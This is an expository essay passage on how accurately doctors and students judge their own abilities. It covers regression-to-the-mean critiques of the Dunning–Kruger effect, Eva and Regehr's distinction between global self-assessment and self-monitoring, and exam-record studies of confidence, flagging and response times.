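The weakest performers would overrate themselves most even if they had no special difficulty in judging their ability. Whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, people at the extremes of one are on average nearer the middle of the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Ward and colleagues warned that this alone could explain such results, and the errors of Violato and Lockyer's specialists were close to what regression would produce.

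Suppose self-ratings correlate with scores at 0.3, both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and people at every level of ability judge themselves equally well. The bottom quarter's scores average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average). Their self-ratings average only 0.38 standard deviations below it (0.3 × 1.27), which is near the 35th percentile. Since their true ranks average between the 12th and 13th percentiles, they overrate themselves by more than 20 percentile points. The top quarter underrate themselves by the same amount.

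No correlation in Parker's study exceeded 0.3. With correlations that weak, the lowest quarter of residents would be expected to predict badly even if they had as much insight as the others, so their poor predictions do not show that they had less.

Kruger and Dunning acknowledged in their original article that regression "virtually guarantees" some overrating at the bottom. They objected that it should then cause equal errors at the top, but the bottom quarter's errors in their data were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. Krueger and Mueller replied in 2002 that people in general think they are better than average. If everyone in the example above also rates themselves 15 percentile points too high, the bottom quarter will overrate themselves by about 37 points and the top quarter will underrate themselves by about 8.

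The humour study fits this account closely. Its 65 students put themselves at the 66th percentile on average, and their self-ratings correlated with their performance at 0.39. The spread of the self-ratings can be worked out from the reported significance test. Based on these figures, a straight-line trend across the whole group predicts that the bottom quarter would rate themselves at about the 57th percentile, close to the 58th that Kruger and Dunning report. The comparison is rough because that quarter had only 16 students.

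The account also explains the opposite pattern in Handke and Friederichs' study, where the best of the German medical students made the largest errors. A general tendency to underestimate oneself increases the errors of top performers and reduces those of the weakest.

Some studies analyse their data in a way that makes weaker performers almost certain to appear to overrate themselves more. In *Nursing students’ clinical judgment skills in simulation and clinical placement*, researchers subtracted an evaluator's score from each student's self-rating and tested whether the difference grew as the evaluator's score fell. If the self-ratings were unrelated to the evaluator's scores, the difference would grow by one point for every point the evaluator's score fell. It grew by 0.79 points in simulations and 1.08 on clinical placements. These figures suggest little agreement in simulations and essentially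 none on placements, but they don't show that weaker students judge themselves less accurately than stronger ones do.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, emphasise a different cause, the limits of the scale. A student who deserves 97 out of 100 can overestimate her mark by only three points but can underestimate it by much more, and the reverse is true of a student who deserves 3. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their marks halfway through a statistics exam and received a bonus point if they came within three marks. A model with random errors and limits at each end of the scale produced the familiar pattern, and they concluded that it needed no psychological explanation.

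Their conclusion seems too strong. The model follows the students' average predictions closely only if its random errors have a standard deviation of about 30 marks, but the gaps between the real predictions and marks had a standard deviation of only about 13. With errors of that size, the model fits badly among the better students. The limits of the scale probably explain some of the pattern, particularly for people with extreme scores, but this study doesn't show that they explain all of it.

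### Attempts to separate the artefact from a real effect

In most of these studies, researchers use the same test both to identify the weak performers and to calculate how far they overrate themselves. The Psychologist's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double-dipping". Test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom group will include some people who were having a bad day. The lowest scorers are therefore not as weak as they seem, as the psychology blog Replication Index explains. If they rate themselves on their usual ability, they may be right and still appear overconfident.

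One solution is to identify the weak performers from other evidence. Feld and colleagues grouped students by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck on the test no longer decided who was in the bottom group. Dunning says in a reply in The Psychologist that the effect became somewhat smaller but "survived quite well". He adds that it also survived in his own group's studies, including *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), after the researchers reduced or removed the influence of unreliable tests.

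These results show that luck on the test is not the whole explanation and that weak performers do overrate themselves, but they don't show why. Even with a perfectly reliable test, self-ratings would correlate imperfectly with ability, and people would tend to think themselves better than average. Those two facts are enough to make weak performers overrate themselves.

To find out whether weak performers have less insight than others, researchers have to look for a pattern that regression would not produce. Gignac and Zajenkowski reasoned that if less able people know less about their own ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's, and the line relating self-ratings to ability should bend. According to Magnus and Peresetsky, Gignac and Zajenkowski tested both predictions in members of the public and found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning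 had. McIntosh and colleagues found that unskilled people did overrate themselves on movement and memory tasks, but the researchers rejected poor insight as the reason.

The largest study suggests the opposite. Jansen and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 participants and built a mathematical model of how a rational person would estimate her own score. In their model, two psychological mechanisms could produce the pattern. Dunning cites the study as support for his original explanation, that people who know less are worse at recognising which answers are right.

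The researchers therefore largely agree that poor performers overrate themselves, but disagree about whether they have an additional deficit. That may depend on the task. People who lack a skill seem more likely to miss their own mistakes in grammar or logic than in movement, where they can often see the result. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), objects to asking whether the effect is "real", because such effects vary in size and even in direction. His point seems to apply to the medical evidence too. Parker's residents and the German students differed in whether the weakest or strongest performers made the larger errors, and neither study can establish how much insight weak doctors have in general.

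### Better ways to measure self-assessment

Ward and colleagues suggest several improvements to the usual design. The simplest is to use several expert raters, so that their individual errors partly cancel out. Another is to make sure everyone judges the same thing. In a 1985 study by Henbest and Fehrsen, medical students wrote their own assessment criteria at the start of a family medicine placement. When they and the faculty used these criteria at the end, their ratings correlated at 0.74, far above the usual figure. However, a single study of students who chose their own criteria can't show that the method would work as well for doctors.

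In several studies, people rated both their colleagues and themselves, and their ratings of colleagues agreed more closely with experts' ratings than their self-ratings did. Unreliable experts and vague scales should affect both kinds of rating, so they can't easily explain the difference. People in these studies seem to have recognised good and bad work in others but been unable or unwilling to apply the same standards to their own.

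In a 1996 study, Regehr and colleagues asked students to rank ten interviewing skills instead of rating each one. Students ordered the skills, with no ties, from the one that needed most work to the one that needed least. An expert who had watched the interview did the same, and the researchers compared the two rankings for each student. A student could no longer seem inaccurate just because she was a generous or harsh marker, and she couldn't avoid distinguishing between her skills by giving herself a 3 for everything. The results were also useful for teaching because they showed her what to practise next.

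The correlation of 0.43 in this study was higher than the averages for overall self-ratings, but ranking has drawbacks. A student has to rank some skills above others even when she is equally good at all of them. Her ranking also doesn't show whether she is competent, since a dangerous doctor and an excellent one could both rank their skills perfectly. Ward and colleagues accept that recognising overall incompetence is still essential to safe practice, so ranking can supplement other measures but not replace them.

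### What survives the criticism

Even after correction for measurement error, the usual results are not evidence of good self-assessment. The average correlation in Zell and Krizan's review was 0.29. If the outside measures had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for their errors would raise the correlation to only 0.37. A corrected correlation of 0.7 would require an average reliability of about 0.17, which is lower than the agreement between the orthopaedic supervisors. Some studies may have used measures that unreliable, but it is hard to believe that most did.

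*How Can I Know What I Don't Know?* (Eva and colleagues, 2004), the McMaster study that Eva later described in his lecture, avoided several of the problems. The students predicted a percentage, so they didn't have to guess what a 5 out of 7 meant, and the test was multiple-choice, so no examiner's opinion affected their scores. They had also had plenty of feedback from earlier rounds. Eva and colleagues expected that such regular testing might help students assess themselves, particularly on factual knowledge.

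The students still couldn't predict their scores. They knew that third-year students usually did better than first-years, so they had some idea of where they stood in the course as a whole. But their previous score predicted their next one much better than their own expectation did. An unreliable test probably doesn't explain this, because if the scores had been mostly chance, the previous score wouldn't have predicted much either. The students apparently made poor use of information they had received that would have improved their predictions.

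It is therefore reasonable to conclude that overall self-ratings are a weak guide to ability, even though many of the individual correlations are underestimates. A regulator could not use self-ratings in place of a test. It also could not use a group's correlation to identify the doctors who judge themselves badly, because the same figure could result from moderate errors by everyone or large errors by a few.

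The dispute over why the weakest performers overrate themselves matters less for this purpose than it does for psychology. In the purely statistical example, the bottom quarter had no special deficit but still placed themselves near the 35th percentile. If everyone also tended to rate themselves 15 points too high, the bottom quarter would think they were average. Many of these doctors would see no particular reason to ask for help, whether they had a special lack of insight or the same limited self-knowledge as everyone else.

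## The theory that separates overall self-assessment from self-monitoring

Eva and Regehr accepted much of the criticism of this research but did not expect better statistics to solve the problem. In *Self-assessment in the health professions* (2005), they argued that doctors need a different kind of judgement from the one researchers had been measuring. In their view, a safe doctor repeatedly judges whether she can handle the problem in front of her.

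### Eva and Regehr's argument

Eva and Regehr (2008), in *“I’ll Never Play Professional Football” and Other Fallacies of Self-Assessment*, describe self-assessment, as people usually mean it, as private, unguided reflection that ends in a summary of one's own knowledge or skill in some area. Colliver had called studies of this ability "guess your grade" research. Eva and Regehr think doctors do badly in such studies because people in general are predisposed to. People overlook relevant information and remember selectively, they benefit from being optimistic about themselves, and their colleagues and supervisors don't always tell them when their work is poor. The McMaster students, for example, overlooked relevant information when they made so little use of their previous test scores.

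The claim about optimism is the weakest of these. Eva and Regehr call excessive optimism about one's abilities a fundamental property of how human brains work, but nearly all the German medical students in Handke and Friederichs' study predicted lower scores than they got. Selective memory and missing feedback can produce errors in either direction, so the argument does not require optimism to be universal.

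Suppose a general practitioner sees a child with a rash she doesn't recognise. It matters much more to the child whether she realises that she doesn't recognise it, and then looks it up or asks somebody, than whether she is in the top or bottom half of her profession at dermatology. Eva and Regehr think this ability probably does more for patient safety than the ability to work out which courses would best fill one's gaps. That is plausible but would be hard to test, since nobody records the harm that each kind of misjudgement causes.

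Regehr had been moving towards this view for some time. In 2002 he and his co-authors argued, as Fraundorf and colleagues summarise it, that doctors need to know when to stop and seek help more than they need to rate their skills precisely. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) treats a similar ability as central to expertise. Experts do much of their work quickly and automatically, and have to judge when to switch to slower, more effortful thinking.

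Eva and Regehr also argue that the two kinds of judgement can conflict in the same person. A doctor may notice each mistake she makes and still keep a flattering opinion of herself, because she finds an excuse every time. Lenora, Abubshait and Ayyan, in *Education Theory Made Practical*, illustrate this with an invented first-year resident called Adam, whose supervisors repeatedly raise concerns about his knowledge and skills. He blames patients who describe their symptoms poorly, lack of sleep, and bad luck with unusual cases, and still believes he is one of the best residents in his year. Any one of these excuses might be true, but Adam is wrong to accept them all.

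A doctor whose overall self-rating is badly wrong may therefore still be good at noticing trouble during a case. Eva and Regehr needed separate evidence to show that doctors are good at this, and they and others later looked for it in experiments with single questions and in studies of clinical work.

They distinguish self-assessment from two further activities that often go by the same name. One is reflection, such as trying to understand why a patient got worse. A doctor can do this well without knowing how she compares with her colleagues. The other is what they call self-directed assessment seeking, the habit of asking for tests, data and other people's opinions and then acting on them. They took this idea from the educationalist David Boud, who had written that self-assessment should commonly involve peers and teachers. On this view, a doctor's ability to predict her test score hardly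 matters as long as she makes good use of the result.

Eva and Regehr also say that researchers should stop asking how well practitioners assess themselves and how to improve their self-assessment. This seems too strong. Zell and Krizan's results for language competence show that some self-ratings are much more informative than others, and it is useful to know which. Eva and Regehr are more convincing when they say that self-assessment will never be a generic skill that a person can learn once and apply to everything.

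### The football fallacy

The title of the 2008 article comes from a conversation at a reception after a talk on self-assessment. A colleague told the speaker that his own self-assessment was fine, because he knew he would never be a professional football player.

Eva and Regehr reply that football, like golf in Kruger and Dunning's account, is unusually easy to judge because a player can see the result. A doctor can't see a flaw in her diagnostic reasoning in the same way.

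They also object to arguing from extreme examples. Suppose a doctor rates herself out of 100 on twelve skills. She correctly gives herself 0 for professional football and opera singing, and 100 for tying her shoelaces and telling the time. The other eight are clinical skills. Her true level is 40 in four of them and 60 in the other four, but she can't tell which are which, so in each group she rates two skills at 40 and two at 60. Her ratings correlate with her true levels at 0.93 across all twelve skills, but at zero across the eight clinical ones. She knows her limits in the colleague's sense, but that doesn't help her choose a course.

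The colleague's reasoning has a logical gap too. In his lecture *The real problem of self-assessment*, Regehr shows it with a table that compares what people believe about their skills with reality. He puts football and singing in the box for things a person does badly and knows he does badly, and giving talks in the box for things he does well and knows he does well. He puts question marks in the two boxes where belief and reality disagree. Nobody can fill in those boxes for himself, because once he realises that he is bad at something he thought he did well, it no longer belongs there. A person who searches his memory for examples of self-assessment will therefore find only correct ones, however many errors he is making. Regehr points out that even the placement of talks is doubtful, since the people who come up to a speaker afterwards always say nice things.

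Eva and Regehr say that most people think they are better than average at assessing themselves. Researchers and teachers who think this of themselves will tend to see poor self-assessment as other people's problem, which a course could fix by making those people more like them. This may help explain why teachers kept trying to train doctors in self-assessment.

### How people judge what they know

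Cognitive psychology, particularly the work of Asher Koriat, explains why judgements made during a task should be better than overall self-ratings. People infer how well they know something from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes and how much else comes to mind with it. According to Fraundorf and colleagues, psychologists have generally rejected the idea that people can directly observe how strong a piece of knowledge is in their memory.

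Some of the best evidence for this comes from very difficult questions to which most people give the same wrong answer. (A milder example is the capital of Australia, which many people believe is Sydney.) Koriat found that on such questions, the more confident people were in an answer, the less likely it was to be right. That couldn't happen if confidence directly reflected knowledge, but it could if people relied on cues, because a famous city comes to mind easily whether or not it is the capital. Koriat also found that confidence rises with the amount of information that comes to mind, even when the information is wrong.

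One common form of this inference is the ease-of-processing heuristic, in which people judge that they have learned something better when it feels easier to take in. In experiments, learners expected to remember words better when the words were in larger print, louder or easier to see, but none of these changes affected what they remembered. The heuristic seems to explain at least some of these errors. Some learners may instead have believed that large print is more memorable, but Fraundorf and colleagues cite other experiments in which ease affected people's judgements and such beliefs did not.

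The heuristic survives because it usually works. People do tend to recall things faster and more fully when they know them well.

A particular case can therefore give a doctor fairly good evidence about her knowledge. When the general practitioner looks at the child's rash, a diagnosis may come to mind at once or only after a struggle. Two diagnoses may seem equally likely, or one may fit everything except the fever. These cues come from trying to use the knowledge she needs for this patient.

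A question about her skill in dermatology gives her much less information to work with. She has to recall a sample of past patients, and the ones she remembers may not be typical. She never learned what happened to many of her patients. She also has to decide how much her mistakes should count, which gives her a chance to excuse them. If the question asks her to compare herself with her colleagues, she has to guess how well they do with patients she has never seen. When she can't remember enough, she can fall back on her general idea of herself as a good or bad doctor. Each of these steps can introduce errors, and more experience won't necessarily remove them.

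Ease of recall affects both answers, since she can also judge her skill in dermatology by how readily successful cases come to mind. The answers differ in how closely that cue is tied to what she is judging. The theory implies that self-ratings should be more accurate when the question is narrower, even if it is still general, which fits the small advantage Zell and Krizan found for ratings of specific abilities.

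### When cues mislead

Cues can also mislead doctors during a task. Doctors often think of the right diagnosis quickly, so they learn to trust diagnoses that come quickly. Fraundorf and colleagues warn that they may then fail to question a wrong one that comes just as fast. For example, when a man has chest pain after a heavy meal, indigestion comes to mind at once and would explain the pain. A doctor who has seen hundreds of such patients may feel no doubt, even if this one is having a heart attack.

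Self-monitoring should therefore work best when a lack of knowledge makes the doctor hesitate, and worst when a mistaken idea feels familiar. A doctor who has never heard of a disease can't notice that she has failed to consider it. She may notice that something is missing, but only when none of the diseases she does know fits the case well.

Regehr accounts for poor self-assessment with Kruger and Dunning's explanation that spotting a mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. But the logic students who did so badly at marking their own answers in Kruger and Dunning's work were self-monitoring. If the explanation applies to medical knowledge, a lack of knowledge should harm a doctor's judgement of a particular case as much as her overall opinion of herself, so it can't explain why the first is better than the second. For that, Eva and Regehr have to rely on the difference in cues,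 along with selective memory and self-image.

The accuracy of a self-assessment also depends on when it is made. In a common type of experiment, people study some material and then estimate how likely they are to remember each item on a later test. Estimates made straight after studying an item correlate with what people later remember at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.75 for estimates made after a delay. Straight after studying, an item is still in mind and feels easy, but that ease is a poor guide to whether people will remember it next month. Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings collected at the end of a course are unlikely to reflect a doctor's long-term knowledge.

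Looking something up can create a similar illusion. In several studies, people who had found information on the internet or in books overestimated how much they knew on their own, although one attempt to repeat the finding failed. In another experiment, people thought they would remember information better when the web page loaded faster. Such overconfidence may do little harm to a doctor who will have the same reference at work, but it matters more if she won't have time to consult it, as in an emergency.

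Experimenters told participants that ease was a misleading guide and asked them to disregard it, but participants could not do so entirely. People also fail to apply their knowledge that memories fade. Those asked how much they would remember after a year gave much the same estimates as those asked about a week, unless the question contained the word "forgetting".

Outside events may alert doctors to some of the errors that feel right. A test result that doesn't fit, or a nurse who asks why the patient is so pale, can make a doctor stop when nothing in her own thinking would have. Eva and Regehr leave it to further research to determine which cues, internal or external, make doctors slow down, and whether slowing down improves patient care.

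### Epstein's account of self-monitoring

In the late 1990s, Ronald Epstein was responsible for assessing medical students' competence at the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York. According to The Hospitalist's *Vigilant Awareness* (2007), he reviewed the research on competence and also examined his own work as a doctor to learn "what made me practice at my best" and what got in the way. His article in JAMA followed in 1999.

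In *Self-monitoring in clinical practice* (2008), Epstein, Siegel and Silberman describe self-monitoring as noticing one's own actions, being curious about their effects, and being willing to use what one notices to do better. It should help doctors catch their technical errors, biases and emotional reactions early. For example, a doctor might notice that she is irritated by a patient and has started to hurry. Even if the diagnosis doesn't feel difficult, her irritation is a reason to check that she has listened properly.

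Eva and Regehr use "self-monitoring" more narrowly, for an immediate response to a particular situation. They focus mainly on whether the doctor recognises that she lacks the knowledge or skill for the case. Epstein and his co-authors also include the doctor's state of mind and her relationship with the patient. They treat self-monitoring as a form of mindfulness, which doctors can cultivate through mental training. The training encourages habits such as treating familiar information as new, thinking of facts as conditional, seeing a situation from several perspectives and questioning oneself.

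These habits might help with the errors that cues miss. A doctor who routinely asks what else could explain chest pain doesn't have to feel unsure before she considers the heart. But the experiments on warnings are a reason for caution, because they show how hard it is to set aside a feeling of ease when told to. Months of practice in paying attention may work better than a brief instruction, but Epstein and his co-authors call their article a preliminary exploration.

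The narrower definition is easier to test. A researcher can ask a doctor how sure she is of a diagnosis and then find out whether it was right. It is much harder to tell whether she noticed her irritation, or whether noticing it changed what she did. Some of the states Epstein describes also can't be checked against a right answer. A trial could still show whether doctors trained in self-monitoring make fewer errors, but that alone would not prove that better self-monitoring was the cause.

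The two accounts are compatible in some respects. Sargeant, Armson and colleagues (2010), in *The Processes and Dimensions of Informed Self-Assessment*, cite a broader definition by Epstein and colleagues that combines external and internal information with continuous self-monitoring. Eva was a co-author of the 2010 paper.

### The case for keeping global judgement

Doctors must make some decisions before there is any case to monitor, so they rely on a view of their general ability. A surgeon considering a post at a hospital that often performs an operation she has rarely done can't wait to see how the first one feels, because she would run into any difficulty only during surgery. A general practitioner also relies on such a view when she decides to manage all her patients who take insulin herself instead of referring them to a specialist, as does a doctor who agrees to cover a colleague's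 clinic.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide what to study. Ward and colleagues say lifelong learning starts when doctors recognise their deficiencies and set suitable goals. Fraundorf and colleagues cite evidence that people who concentrate on difficult material end up knowing more than people who concentrate on easy material, so it helps to be able to tell the two apart. A doctor may also know things about her work that a testing body doesn't. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon who treats only adult hips and knees has good reason to skip questions about children's shoulders.

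Self-monitoring can supply some of this knowledge. Tweed and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to check something now from deciding whether to refresh one's understanding of best practice. A doctor who keeps having to check the same thing has a fairly good answer to both questions. But she will only collect the gaps she notices, and she also has to consider them together without excusing them, which Eva and Regehr doubt she will do. Writing the gaps down may help, since the diaries in Amery and Lapwood's study revealed needs that the doctors' self-ratings had missed.

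It is also unclear whether people who choose what to study learn more. Fraundorf and colleagues report that learners in laboratory studies did better when they chose for themselves than when researchers divided the time equally or gave more of it to items that most people find hard. A meta-analysis of classroom studies found little or no benefit for students. The laboratory results may not apply well to global self-assessment, because choosing which items to review is closer to self-monitoring than to rating oneself in cardiology. Nobody seems to know whether doctors would choose better topics than a computer program using their past test results.

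Eva and Regehr accept that doctors need a general view of their strengths and weaknesses. They think it should come from outside evidence, and that researchers should study how doctors can learn to accept and use such evidence. To illustrate the danger of going without it, they cite an Ontario programme that reviews family doctors' competence, in which working in isolation was the second-best predictor of incompetence. Isolated doctors get less feedback, though weaker doctors may also be more likely to end up working alone.

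This answers much of the objection, since the surgeon considering a new post would do better to check her complication rates, or ask a colleague to watch her operate, than to rely on her opinion of herself. It works less well without such evidence. Few doctors have a recent test score or audit for every condition they treat, and the general practitioner still has to decide what to do about her patients on insulin. She can at least check her records for something specific, such as how often in the past year she had to change a dose she had set.

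## Experiments and examination records on judging single questions

Eva and Regehr's theory predicts that people who can't estimate their total score on a test should still be able to tell which questions they are getting wrong. Eva and Regehr first tested this with trivia questions. Later studies tested medical students and candidates for a medical licence.

### Answering or passing on trivia questions

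Psychologists who study memory had already developed a suitable method. As Fraundorf and colleagues describe it, people answer general-knowledge questions, such as which chemical process forms glucose in plants, and may decline any of them. They lose money for a wrong answer but not for declining. They then go through the questions again and have to answer every one. This second round lets researchers tell whether people declined a question because they didn't know the answer or because they were just being cautious. In several such experiments, people were much less likely to be right on the questions they had declined.

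Eva and Regehr used a similar design in *Knowing when to look it up* (2007). They gave participants 60 trivia questions and told them to answer when they felt confident and pass otherwise. Afterwards, they had participants return to the questions they had passed and give their best guess. The researchers also timed each decision and asked participants to estimate their total number right.

Participants passed more often on questions that they later got wrong. When they chose to answer, they took longer to make that choice on questions they then got wrong. They could also rank topics, to some extent, by how well they knew them. Fraundorf and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can tell which categories they know better, such as science or history. But participants' estimates of their total scores correlated poorly with their actual scores.

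The result for topics falls between the other two. As in Regehr's 1996 study of interviewing skills, a person can overrate herself on every topic and still rank the topics correctly.

Eva and Regehr (2011), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, reported two more studies and added a third measure, people's stated confidence in each answer they gave. Performance was strongly related to the decision to answer or pass, how long that decision took, and stated confidence. Overall self-assessments were again poorly correlated with performance. Across their experiments, they used both short-answer and multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on seeing the right answer among the options.

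Passing on a question is better evidence of self-monitoring than answering slowly. Passing is a deliberate decision, so it shows fairly directly that a person thinks she may be wrong. Slowness may mean only that she is searching her memory and finding little. Koriat and Ackerman (2010), in *Choice latency as a cue for children’s subjective confidence*, describe research in which adults were less confident in answers that took them longer to reach. They found the same in schoolchildren, and the link was stronger in higher grades. Even so, a study that records only response times can't show that people doubted their answers.

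### Medical students' confidence in their answers

*Influences on medical students' self-regulated learning after test completion*, by Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012), applied the method to 67 medical students taking a multiple-choice test. The students correctly answered 71% of the questions they attempted and 40% of those they had first skipped. Their confidence averaged 70 for right answers and 46 for wrong ones.

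At those percentages, a student who attempted 70 out of 100 questions would get about 50 right and 20 wrong. Of the 30 she skipped, she would have got 12 right and 18 wrong. Looking up all 30 would prevent 18 of her 38 errors but require 12 unnecessary searches. That is useful, but she would still make the other 20 errors, more than half, without stopping to check.

The students then reviewed the questions with the correct answers marked. They spent 8.3 seconds on each question they had got wrong and 4.0 on each they had got right. They paid particular attention when the result contradicted their decision, for example when they had chosen to answer and were wrong. So they acted on their misjudgements once they could see them, though doctors don't usually see the correct answer.

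Tweed and colleagues studied self-monitoring on a larger scale, in 737 students at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Each student took four progress tests over two years and rated their certainty about every answer on the four-step scale described earlier. The table compares the least advanced students with the most advanced.

| Certainty | Second-years, 2015: share of answers | Second-years, 2015: share right | Fifth-years, 2016: share of answers | Fifth-years, 2016: share right |
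|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 27.0% | 14.1% | 40.1% |
| Low | 40.8% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 45.0% |
| Moderate | 14.2% | 58.7% | 27.8% | 68.7% |
| High | 8.6% | 78.7% | 23.8% | 88.0% |

The share of right answers rises with each level of confidence, though the lowest two levels have similar shares. Students also knew more than they thought, because even the answers they called guesses were right more than 20% of the time. Each question had between 5 and 16 options, so blind guessing would succeed at most 20% of the time.

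The highest confidence rating matters most for safety, because a student who chooses it says she would act without consulting anyone. Across all the tests, 84.2% of answers with this rating were right, so nearly one in six were wrong.

The fifth-years' high-certainty answers were more accurate than the second-years', but they gave many more of them, so they made more high-certainty errors, 2.9 per 100 questions compared with about 1.8. The second-years had said they would need help with 97% of the questions they got wrong, but they had said the same of 91% of all their answers, and no working doctor could check that often. As students learn more they check less, so they may miss a larger share of their remaining errors even if their judgement is improving.

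Tweed and colleagues also used two criteria to judge whether individual students were monitoring themselves adequately. A student's share of right answers had to rise significantly with her certainty, and her high-certainty answers could not be right significantly less often than those of the three year groups combined. Students met both criteria in 87.3% of the 2,948 test results, and 70.8% of students met them on all four tests.

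The second criterion is lenient towards students who are rarely certain. With a group figure of 84%, a student who got six of ten high-certainty answers right would still meet it, because ten answers are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The criterion also partly measures knowledge, since it compares younger students' answers with those of a group that includes older ones. It is therefore unsurprising that 80.5% of the students who always reached the required standard of knowledge also always met the monitoring criteria, compared with one of the 15 who never reached it.

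Asking people to rate their confidence may also change how they perform, so a rating study may alter some of the thinking it is meant to measure. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* describes a study in which senior managers solved 36 reasoning puzzles. Those who rated their confidence after each puzzle did worse than those who didn't. In other studies, Double and Birney found that such ratings improved the performance of confident people, while less confident people were more likely to do worse.

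### The Canadian licensing exam

In 2012 a team that included Eva and Regehr avoided this problem by using records of a real exam. They examined the results of 3,597 candidates who took the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying exam, which medical students usually sit before starting supervised practice. The exam had 196 multiple-choice questions with five options each. A computer recorded how long candidates spent on each question, whether they flagged it to come back to, and whether they changed their answer.

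Candidates spent an average of 68.3 seconds on questions they first answered wrongly and 56.5 seconds on those they first answered correctly. They flagged 10.0% of the questions they first got wrong and 5.8% of those they first got right. They changed 24.0% of their wrong first answers and 8.4% of their correct ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they classified questions by the final answer instead of the first.

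Nearly all candidates took longer, on average, over questions they got wrong than over those they got right. If the differences in time follow a bell curve, the reported effect sizes imply that this was true of more than 98% of the strongest group and about 88% of the weakest.

But even a very consistent difference can be little help with a particular question. Suppose a candidate's first answer is right on 140 questions out of 200. At the average rates, she flags eight of the questions she got right and six of the 60 she got wrong. A flagged answer is more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one (43% against 29%), but she leaves nine-tenths of her wrong answers unflagged and about 46 of the 60 unchanged. She probably doubts more answers than she flags, because there is little point in returning to a question if she has no idea of the answer.

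All three differences were larger in candidates with higher scores. This might mean that better candidates are better at recognising their errors, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. The researchers preferred the explanation that stronger candidates know more areas of medicine and so have more opportunities to monitor themselves well. They also noted that others had attributed similar patterns to test-taking skill, which tends to go with knowledge.

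Lucky guesses probably explain some of it too. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) pointed out that people sometimes guess right on a multiple-choice question they know nothing about, which makes their monitoring look less accurate than it is. With five options, a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will get 60% right, and a sixth of her right answers will be lucky guesses. For a candidate who knows 80%, about a twentieth will be. If both spend 50 seconds on questions they know and 70 on guesses, the gap between wrong and right answers will be 16.7 seconds for the weaker candidate and 19.0 for the stronger, although both monitor themselves perfectly. The difference between the two gaps is fairly small, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

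It would be useful to know which candidates monitor themselves poorly. Candidates' results were fairly consistent across six subjects on the measures based on changed answers (reliability 0.79) and flagging (0.73), but much less so on response time (0.38). The reliability of their exam scores was 0.88. However, correlations among the three measures were only 0.04 to 0.21, so a candidate who was good at flagging her errors was hardly more likely than others to slow down on them. Unreliable measurement can't explain such a low correlation between flagging and changing answers. There may be no single ability to monitor oneself, even within one exam.

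Asking people whether they are good at judging their own answers is not much use either, since their reply would be another global self-assessment. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who were more confident on tests of reasoning and perception gave themselves higher scores on a questionnaire about monitoring their own thinking. At a given level of confidence, those who performed better tended to give themselves lower scores. The association with performance was modest, and good performance is not the same as good monitoring, but the result still casts doubt on the questionnaire.

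### Differences between people and differences within one person

Global self-assessment did badly in these experiments and self-monitoring did well, but the researchers judged them by different comparisons, and a group can do perfectly on one and fail completely on the other. They tested global self-assessment by correlating estimated totals with actual totals, which compares people with each other. For self-monitoring, they mostly compared each person's passing, flagging and confidence between questions she got right and questions she got wrong.

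Three hypothetical doctors score 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 when they have to answer every question. When allowed to skip questions, each skips exactly the ones she would have got wrong, so their self-monitoring is perfect. But when asked to estimate their scores on all ten questions, they say 7, 5 and 7. The lowest and highest scorers give the same estimate, and the correlation between estimates and scores is zero.

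Conversely, three other doctors with the same scores might remember last year's results and correctly predict 4, 6 and 8, but toss a coin to choose which questions to pass. Their global self-assessment would be perfect, but it wouldn't help them find their errors.

Eva and Regehr's results are therefore not a paradox. They also don't show that one kind of judgement is several times more accurate than the other, because the two findings are on different scales. Agrawal and colleagues' figures can be converted to a correlation between attempting a question and getting it right. If students attempted between 50% and 80% of the questions, the correlation would be about 0.26 to 0.31, which is close to the average of 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found between people's self-ratings and their performance.

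Calling the two abilities equal on this basis would be just as misleading. Luck partly determines whether someone gets a single question right, which limits how well anything can predict it. Luck largely averages out over a whole test, so a correlation of 0.3 is more impressive for single answers than for a total score. A fairer conclusion is that people's doubts help identify which answers are wrong, while their estimated totals are of little use in predicting who will score highest.

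### Do hard questions inflate the result?

A person can take longer over questions she gets wrong without having any insight into her own thinking, because hard questions often take longer to read and think through, and people get more of them wrong.

A candidate can spend longer on the questions she gets wrong simply because more of them are hard. For example, on a test of 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, she might get 90% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones right, spending 50 seconds on every easy question and 70 on every hard one, whether or not she knows the answer. Her 30 wrong answers would take an average of 66.7 seconds, and her 70 right ones 57.1. The difference of nearly ten seconds is close to the 12 or so in the Canadian exam.

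Someone who skips questions that look obscure will also skip many she would have got wrong. This may not matter to a patient, who benefits when the doctor slows down on a hard case even if every other doctor would find it hard too. But it makes the contrast with global self-assessment unfair, because self-monitoring gets credit for recognising hard questions, and that skill doesn't help a person judge whether she knows more than others taking the same test.

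The Canadian exam provides a partial check. For 120 of the 196 questions, the computer chose the difficulty based on how well the candidate had been doing in that subject, which should have reduced the variation in difficulty. The researchers found the same patterns for these questions as for the rest, but some variation must have remained. A stronger check would be to test, for each question, whether the candidates who got it wrong had spent longer on it, or flagged it more often, than those who got it right. The records would allow this for the 24 questions in the first section, which all 3,597 candidates answered, but the researchers averaged each candidate's results across questions.

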